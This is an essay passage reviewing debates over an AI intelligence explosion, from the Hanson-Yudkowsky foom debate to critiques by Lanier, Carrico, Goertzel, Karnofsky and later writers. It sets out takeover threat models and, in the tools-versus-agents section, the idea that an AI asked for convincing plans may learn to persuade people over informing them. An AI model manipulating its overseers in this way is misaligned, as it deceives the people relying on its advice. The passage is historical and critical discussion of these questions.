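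Yudkowsky objected that the two sides of a disagreement aren't always in the same position. A dreamer may be convinced that he is awake, but this gives people who are awake little reason to doubt that they are. Likewise, a biologist needn't move towards creationism just because creationists are confident. He also argued that a view may be popular only because it came first, so a rival that survives without this advantage may have better arguments.

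The first objection is correct, but it doesn't help people find out which side they are on, since a creationist can use it too. The second is weaker, because astrology has also survived as a minority view. Finney's rule is still a good default for someone with no special knowledge, but it doesn't specify whose opinions to average. Hanson pointed out that most AI researchers and growth economists would expect far slower growth than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky doubted that experts on human economies were experts on this question. Deciding which people were informed raised the same problem as deciding which past events were similar.

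Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed bringing in a referee. Hanson suggested his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and economic growth. Yudkowsky checked that Hanson hadn't already discussed the question with Jones, then agreed to get Jones's opinion by email.

Finney thought the debate should not end in polite disagreement. Commenting on one of Yudkowsky's last posts, he wrote, "There is no respectful way to agree to disagree." He reasoned that each side has to conclude that the other is irrational, dishonest or not seeking the truth. Another reader later replied, convincingly, that evolution has probably given people somewhat different priors and nobody knows how to correct for the differences, so two honest people may go on disagreeing without either being able to find the mistake.

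### Thorstad on growth

In his later paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond us, as an intelligence explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. A well-known 1960 model implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion.

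He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Diminishing returns like these don't necessarily prevent an explosion. Suppose chip designers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of their thinking. If every doubling takes the same amount of thought and the first takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the series ends within four years. Now add Thorstad's figure. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. The second doubling then takes

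2 years × 1.14 / 2 = 1.14 years

The third doubling takes about 0.65 years, and the whole series still ends in under five years. Progress would stop accelerating only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the one before.

But this calculation leaves out the factories and experiments that designers also need, which don't speed up just because the designers think faster. Ideas may also become much harder to find near physical limits. Hanson made a similar objection in 2008, saying that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out whatever slows them down. Thorstad is right that believers in an intelligence explosion still have to show that the real feedback loop is strong enough to cause one.

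### What each man later said

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best earlier programs within weeks. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his side. The program was quite simple, one laboratory had built it, and it did not need centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is not much evidence about what general intelligence needs. Hanson was right to be cautious, because Go has exact rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, which is impossible for most of what people do.

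Hanson hadn't changed his mind about the main question either. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 response to Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was surprised by how little design it took to make AI systems general, and how quickly they improved when companies gave them more computing power. But he admitted that AI might reach human level or somewhat beyond without redesigning itself, a step he had once thought necessary for fast progress. This concession is important because self-improvement had been the main reason he gave for expecting a sudden leap.

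*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's scenario less likely, and that the researcher Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual progress. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of the two men's predictions, puts Hanson's probability that AI will lead to disaster below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 99. Another comment warns that they may not mean the same thing by disaster. Even so, their views seem to have moved further apart since 2008, despite much the same evidence.

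Their original probabilities are hard to score. If Yudkowsky gave a sudden takeover a 10 per cent chance and Hanson gave it 1 per cent, a takeover would favour Yudkowsky's estimate by 10 to 1, but if one never happens, that would favour Hanson's by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90).

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has advanced quickly since then, but without a single sudden leap. In March 2025 the research organisation METR reported that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AI systems have also almost caught up with professional forecasters. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier.

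There is less evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs. It made one important part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AI did help to build AI here, but the overall gain was small because the rest of the work took as long as before. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Engelbart's tools.

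METR also tested the effect on programmers. In early 2025 it gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and let them use AI on a random selection of these. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, developers from the first study seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the uncertainty was large and some of them avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without it. Because the results changed so much within a year, the first is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

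These results count against some of the 2008 predictions. Brain emulation didn't come first, and nobody wrote a general AI by hand. Companies instead trained large networks on enormous amounts of human writing, which neither man had predicted. Yudkowsky was closer about how simple a general system could be. Hanson was closer about how much it would need to take from accumulated human knowledge, and he has so far been right that no single project would leave the rest of the world far behind.

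Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks or months remains untested, because it assumes machines that can do nearly all human work. Yudkowsky's threshold for explosive self-improvement is also untested. Steady progress so far doesn't refute it, since the radiation in the Chicago nuclear pile also levelled off each time the control rods were pulled out further, until the last. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross the threshold by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. His prediction will have failed if AI systems can write such textbooks and progress stays gradual.

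## Outside critics: faith, authority and lack of a track record

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI but accepted the same standards of reasoning. Other critics doubted that the Singularitarians met those standards, and accused them of disguising a faith as reasoning, claiming a superior rationality they had never demonstrated, and deferring too much to Yudkowsky.

### Lanier on "cybernetic totalism"

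Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought many of his fellow computer scientists had adopted a dogma, which he named "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He listed six beliefs, including that people are no more than patterns of information and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity. Its followers also expected computers to become "the ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life", perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this last belief an eschatology, a religious doctrine about the end of the world.

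Lanier named Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec rather than the Singularitarians, but people on the Extropians list thought the description fitted their own circle. In *A harrumph at the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2000) told the list that Lanier was criticising "Singularitarian thinking (as it is known around here)". Some subscribers took the criticism well. Fabulich called the essay "a fantastically good piece of work", and Sandberg admitted that there was a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" on the subject, some of it his own. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accepted at least one of Lanier's six objections.

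Criticism of Kurzweil did not necessarily apply to Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him about a great deal. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* says that its writer's 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was one of Kurzweil's disciples.

Lanier asked readers to judge his objection to the eschatology separately from the rest, because it was about computers. Processors were doubling in speed every year and a half, and twenty doublings in thirty years would make them about a million times faster. But software wasn't keeping up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index his files, while his new, far faster one had to run all night. Disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connections to disks, and for many tasks the work more than doubles when the data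 doubles. For example, comparing every pair among 1,000 files takes about 500,000 comparisons, while 2,000 files take about 2 million. He concluded that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the last half-century of software was any guide to the next.

This is an outside view, like Hanson's, and events have partly tested it. Nothing like the cataclysm happened in 2020. But programmers didn't have to get much better at writing software by hand, because companies learned to train networks on examples instead. Lanier had dismissed the hope that computers would "somehow become smart on their own". He was more perceptive when he complained that AI researchers no longer seemed to care how their programs worked. That worry applies even more to today's networks, because their makers can't read the rules the networks have learned.

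He also doubted that people would recognise a superhuman mind. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. Lanier pointed out that the machine might pass because the judge had become less intelligent. Americans, he wrote, already borrow money they don't need just to raise the credit scores that simple programs give them, which makes the programs seem clever. This is a fair warning about any test that relies on someone's impression, but it applies much less when a machine produces something people can check, such as a formal proof.

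### Carrico's "Robot Cult"

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, was much ruder. On his blog, Amor Mundi, he called the Singularitarians a "Robot Cult" and Yudkowsky its "would-be High Priest". He thought people who calculated the odds of a machine god were really brooding about their own power and helplessness in a time of rapid technical change.

In 2007 a commenter signing as "Utilitarian" reduced Carrico's views to ten numbered points and answered each one. He accepted several, agreeing that nobody was likely to ever achieve literal immortality, that transhumanists took too little notice of mainstream scientists' doubts, and that some AI developers, including Goertzel, had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

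His eighth point was the charge that Singularitarians were religious cultists who believed in an end of the world, superhuman beings and an escape from the flesh. Utilitarian granted some resemblance in motives. But he wrote that people also take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives, and that critics could compare environmentalism or socialism to religion in the same way. He argued that people had to examine the Singularitarians' claims to find out whether they were right.

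He was right to separate the two questions. A sick man's wish to recover explains why he takes a pill, but it has no bearing on whether the pill kills bacteria. The resemblance to religion can still be weak evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of groups who wrongly expect the world to be transformed talk about it in religious terms, and so do 40 per cent of groups who rightly expect it. Someone who gave a group a 10 per cent chance of being right, and then noticed the religious language, should lower that to

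(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05

A good argument about what machines can do could easily outweigh the resemblance to religious faith. The resemblance is a better reason to distrust the believers' confidence, because a person who longs to live forever provides very weak evidence by being certain that a machine will soon make it possible.

Carrico said he would not discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates knew what "intelligent" means. He also said the ways Utilitarian had mentioned of creating it were "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was pointless. These positions are hard to hold together, because someone who thinks a word has no clear meaning has no basis for calling the thing nearly impossible. Goertzel credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a good answer to the first objection. In a 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that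 "intelligence" may well be a jumble of abilities, and that an intelligence explosion needs only some of the important ones to keep improving one another.

Another of the blog's commenters argued that nobody inside the movement could examine its claims impartially, "because of the cultism". Utilitarian replied that he wanted outsiders cleverer than Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky to study the problem, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers. The commenter compared this to asking brilliant people to study the Scientologists' case against psychiatry. Researchers later carried out such surveys, and Goertzel reports that most of the experts expected human-level AI this century, on average around the middle of it. He had helped to run one of the surveys at a conference for people trying to build such machines, so its respondents were not typical, but the belief did extend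 beyond the movement.

The same commenter remembered an SL4 subscriber blaming himself in 2004 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and nobody on the list finding this outrageous. He was quoting from memory and declined to look the message up. If he remembered correctly, some people on SL4 had badly misjudged how close they were to creating an AI. Even Utilitarian put the chance of an amateur doing it by accident at almost zero.

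He also quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that when a mistake would be disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Russell said that burning heretics might have been right if the theology behind it had been completely true, but the slightest doubt made it wrong. Utilitarian objected that this would rule out nearly all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. But a failed campaign is rarely a disaster, so Russell's rule would allow it. The rule counts heavily against the Singularitarians' original plan to create a superintelligence as fast as possible, but much less against later attempts to make one safe.

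Members of the community had noticed the danger of faith themselves. Sandberg had made his remark about "the Will of God", and Vinge had warned about ideologies that are both good and inevitable. The young Yudkowsky's certainty that the Singularity would be good was faith in More's sense, because he had no evidence for it. But he gave it up over several years, partly in response to argument, which people with a fixed faith don't usually do.

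### Goertzel's missing argument

A belief is hard to judge on its substance if nobody has written down the argument for it. In October 2010, in an essay on the website of IEET, a think tank with many transhumanist members, Goertzel complained that the Singularity Institute had never done so. He had been the institute's director of research and was still an adviser, so he wasn't quite an outsider. He also had his own AI project to defend, and some of the institute's supporters had told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

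He called their view the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds an advanced AI without first proving it safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Although the community took an intense interest in rationality, he had not found "a clear logical argument" for the idea anywhere, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
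2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its makers have proved it friendly, such an AI will very probably end up with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the other three. He wrote that human values have changed for thousands of years and seem fairly robust. He thought a sudden leap was very unlikely until a machine had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected gradual progress towards that point.

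He accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, but it doesn't quite. If "fairly likely" in the third premise means 0.6 and "very probably" in the fourth means 0.9, the chance of disaster by this route is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. That is terrifying, but too low to justify "very probably". Numbering the steps makes this kind of gap easier to find. To reach 90 per cent, the institute's supporters would have needed to be almost certain of a sudden leap or to describe other routes to disaster.

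Goertzel also said that showing that something is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. That is true, but people also take precautions against unlikely disasters, and even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would justify great caution. He proposed learning about machine ethics by experiment, starting with "artificial toddlers" and robot maids. Whether that is safe depends on how suddenly the machines improve, which he and the institute disagreed about most.

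The institute partly accepted his complaint. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its director in 2011, published a dialogue with him the next year. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with what the two agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. That July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) admitted that the institute's arguments were "often vague". He quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson, filling the gaps with guesses, and "still ended up with very little".

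Muehlhauser then argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, that people can improve the odds that they will, and that this work should start now. This version is much easier to defend because it doesn't need a sudden leap, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. Goertzel could have accepted every step and gone on building his AI, since the argument doesn't imply that he would probably kill everyone.

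### Karnofsky's assessment

Muehlhauser was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donating to the Singularity Institute would do much good.

Karnofsky spent a lot of time checking. He interviewed the institute's staff, who told him, for example, about a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on diet (Karnofsky 2011). He argued at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). He also read most of "the Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality.

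Karnofsky published his conclusions in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained that GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but that the arguments were his own. He thought its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational but had no good evidence for it. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he did not think that writing well about rationality was evidence of being unusually rational, since a person can write enjoyable and accurate essays about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play.

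He thought better evidence would be successful businesses, important awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He agreed with Yudkowsky's own warning against calling anyone rational except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". The institute had little such evidence. It published few papers for its size, and it seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of that year's budget. It had few impressive endorsements, though Tallinn had quoted Moshe Looks, a leading AI developer at Google, who told colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

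Karnofsky worried that unearned confidence would harm the institute's thinking. People who believe they are more rational than their critics can blame the critics when an argument fails to persuade, instead of improving the argument. They may also hire only people who share their assumptions, and trust untested theories. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched on a superintelligence, even after 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument that it was safe. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

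### How much should rational people achieve?

Muehlhauser still thought the institute's staff were more rational than most people, but he conceded that they had "often overestimated their own rationality, myself included". He also called its leaders' past decisions about running the organisation "pretty irrational". Courts had ordered two former employees who stole money to repay it, and at least three members of staff now checked the accounts regularly.

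In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Muehlhauser added that he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved the same problem before, and doing what they said. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

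One reader suggested that since the institute had ignored standard books on running a charity, it might also have ignored the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream researchers. Another replied that new charities commonly take years to learn how to run themselves and that the institute hadn't been unusually foolish. This is a reasonable defence of an ordinary charity, but supporters had claimed that the institute's people reasoned unusually well.

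Muehlhauser objected to Karnofsky's main test. He wrote that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, so anyone who wants success would do better to inherit a billion dollars. Karnofsky answered that he believed rationality strongly predicted success among people as well off and well educated as the institute's supporters.

The missing achievements count for much more if Karnofsky was right. Suppose that a group of ordinary rationality has a 10 per cent chance of achieving something impressive in ten years, and that an observer begins with a 50 per cent belief that the institute's staff are exceptionally rational. If exceptional rationality raises the chance of success only to 20 per cent, then after ten years without one the observer's belief should be

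0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47 per cent

If it raises the chance to 80 per cent, the belief should fall to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent

A commenter on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* suggested why the two men might both be right. Psychologists mostly test for obvious errors, such as letting a random number influence an estimate. These errors are easy to demonstrate in a laboratory but are rarely anyone's biggest problem. People may learn to avoid them and still make the mistakes that matter most, such as never asking an expert how to run a charity.

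If Muehlhauser is right that rationality, as people can currently teach it, makes little difference to success, then the institute's efforts to teach it would do less for the world than its supporters hoped. A donor could also reasonably decline to give without showing that the staff were irrational. The institute was asking for money to do something extraordinarily difficult, so it needed evidence that it could.

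Some readers put this as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a claim with enormous consequences isn't automatically improbable. Global warming would have huge effects, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat. This is correct about AI risk, but the readers were asking about the institute, and standard physics doesn't show whether a particular charity will spend a donation well.

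### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought the institute had missed an important distinction between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent is a program that carries out its own plan. He wrote that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that a superhuman tool would be much safer than the superhuman agent the institute seemed to want.

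Yudkowsky replied that advice can be dangerous as well. A chess program can recommend a move, but nobody can follow its full reasoning, which is a search through billions of positions. People who act on a superhuman machine's plans would often have to take them on trust. If the programmers ask for plans that people find convincing, the machine may learn to convince rather than to inform. He also objected that critics kept blaming the institute for ignoring the one obvious solution, though each had a different one in mind. Kurzweil, for example, wanted people to merge with machines.

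That is a good answer to the charge of negligence, since nobody can refute every proposal in advance. But it doesn't explain why the institute's basic papers assumed that an advanced AI would have goals. A commenter who was a system administrator gave the best practical reply to Karnofsky. He said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they answered it reliably, he let them act without asking him. Companies have since done the same with AI systems, which now carry out long programming tasks by themselves.

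### One unchallengeable leader?

The commenter on Carrico's blog who had written of "cultism" took his definition from a book on authoritarian gurus, which described a cult as a group whose leader is "unchallengeable and considered infallible". Utilitarian answered that he couldn't find a single guru, and that Bostrom, Kurzweil, Goertzel, Sandberg and Yudkowsky regularly criticised one another. He admitted that three of them, including Yudkowsky, had some fans who were too uncritical, but said that the most capable Singularitarians didn't treat any of them as infallible.

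Goertzel remembers more reverence than that. He wrote in 2015 that Yudkowsky had "an almost transhuman status" among many enthusiasts in the institute's early years, and that he often heard people say Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly. Goertzel was writing years later and had long been Yudkowsky's rival, but he knew the people concerned and praised Yudkowsky warmly in the same article, so he probably wasn't inventing it.

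Such admiration can discourage dissent even if the leader never asks to be admired. If a subscriber believes Yudkowsky is the cleverest person alive and finds what looks like a mistake in his reasoning, she will probably decide that she has misunderstood him and say nothing. His power over the mailing lists, which he had used to remove Loosemore, gave people another reason to stay silent.

The reaction to Karnofsky is evidence against the view that the institute's supporters thought their leader infallible. LessWrong's readers gave his criticism 329 points and Muehlhauser's reply 69. One reader was "blown away" by how well Karnofsky had written and thought that the institute should hire him. Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints before they appeared. But this happened in 2012, on a site with thousands of readers who had never been on SL4. Karnofsky was also courteous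 and could influence donors, advantages that Loosemore had lacked.

### Later groups

Most of the recent criticism concerns people who came after the early Singularitarians. In a 2025 essay for *Asterisk* magazine, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", Ozy Brennan described several small, troubled groups that formed around the rationalist community. The best known is the Zizians, whom the authorities have linked to several killings. Brennan, a member of the community, talked to people with inside knowledge of such groups.

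Brennan thought the Sequences had helped create the conditions for these groups. Readers came away believing there was an art of thinking well, and that those who mastered it could help decide humanity's future. When some found that reading blog posts hadn't transformed them, they were open to anyone who promised to do it. The groups did the most harm when members lived, worked and socialised only with one another, and when they thought the fate of the world depended on what they did.

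Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, which connects these groups to the early Singularitarians, but only indirectly, because the groups formed in the 2010s under other leaders. Brennan's interviews can suggest how the groups went wrong, but they can't show that rationalists form cults more often than other people do. That would require a comparison with, for example, the number of such groups among an equal number of young people who had moved to an unfamiliar city to join a political or religious movement.

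*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that seven overlapping movements, including Extropianism, Singularitarianism and LessWrong's rationalism, descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build general AI. Some of its evidence comes from the early period, including a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996 that contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. He apologised publicly for the message in 2023.

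One subscriber's message can't establish what the others thought, though it is an ugly example of where ranking people by intelligence can lead. Gebru and Torres are right that the movements share many members, but common origins don't show that members of one believe what members of another believe, or that their arguments are wrong. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already made a similar objection in 2023, when people were beginning to use the word TESCREAL. They thought the term lumped together people with opposed politics and ignored transhumanism's long-standing left wing, to which Hughes belonged.

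Gebru and Torres also object that a few people are deciding for everyone else. The early documents strongly support this objection. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan did not require asking the rest of humanity, and his mailing list for carrying it out did not allow debate about whether the result was desirable.

Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, finds the same attitude among today's technology billionaires. In *More Everything Forever* (2025) he describes their belief in technological salvation, which turns every problem into a technical one, suits their business interests and promises an escape from death. Like Lanier, Becker criticizes this kind of faith, but he also criticizes the power of those who hold it. The early Singularitarians hoped to escape death too, but they had almost no money or influence, so Becker's profit-based explanation doesn't fit them.

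### After AI risk became respectable

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, AI safety began as the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" and grew into a respectable field, with teams at the leading AI companies. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, possibly including the difference between tools and agents. He stopped believing this when he got to know the experts better. He now works at Anthropic on its policy for managing the risks of advanced AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

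Popularity doesn't refute the charge of faith, since many religions have been popular. But Karnofsky's reason for changing his mind is some evidence against it, because if AI researchers had known of a decisive objection, he should have found it when he went looking. The Singularitarians' critics had often assumed that serious people stayed away because the ideas weren't worth their time. Carrico predicted in 2007 that Bostrom's association with transhumanists would do enormous damage to his reputation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead made him one of the most influential writers on AI, although the message he had sent to the Extropians did eventually hurt his reputation.

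Bostrom's book also answered much of Goertzel's complaint. Goertzel thought that nearly all of its main ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing, but that Bostrom had set them out far more systematically, so that critics could examine them. Goertzel still objected that people used arguments that disaster was possible as if they had shown it was likely.

The early Singularitarians recognised before almost anyone else that superhuman AI deserved serious attention, but they deserve less credit for foresight than this history might suggest. In 2000 most of them wanted to build it as soon as possible, and most people who now worry about AI think this would have been a terrible idea. Yudkowsky has a better claim to foresight than the movement he started, because he changed his mind about the danger long before the experts became interested. Still, one good judgement is a short track record,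 and he also expected programmers to write the first general AI by hand.

Karnofsky came to demand less of a track record. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he had "moderated significantly" his view that good work needs clear measures of success and regular feedback. He had learned from the history of philanthropy that many people achieved remarkable things mainly by reasoning and reflection. He allowed for historians' tendency to remember the successes, though it is hard to know how much to allow. For every donor who succeeded this way, several others may have reasoned just as carefully, wasted their money and been forgotten.
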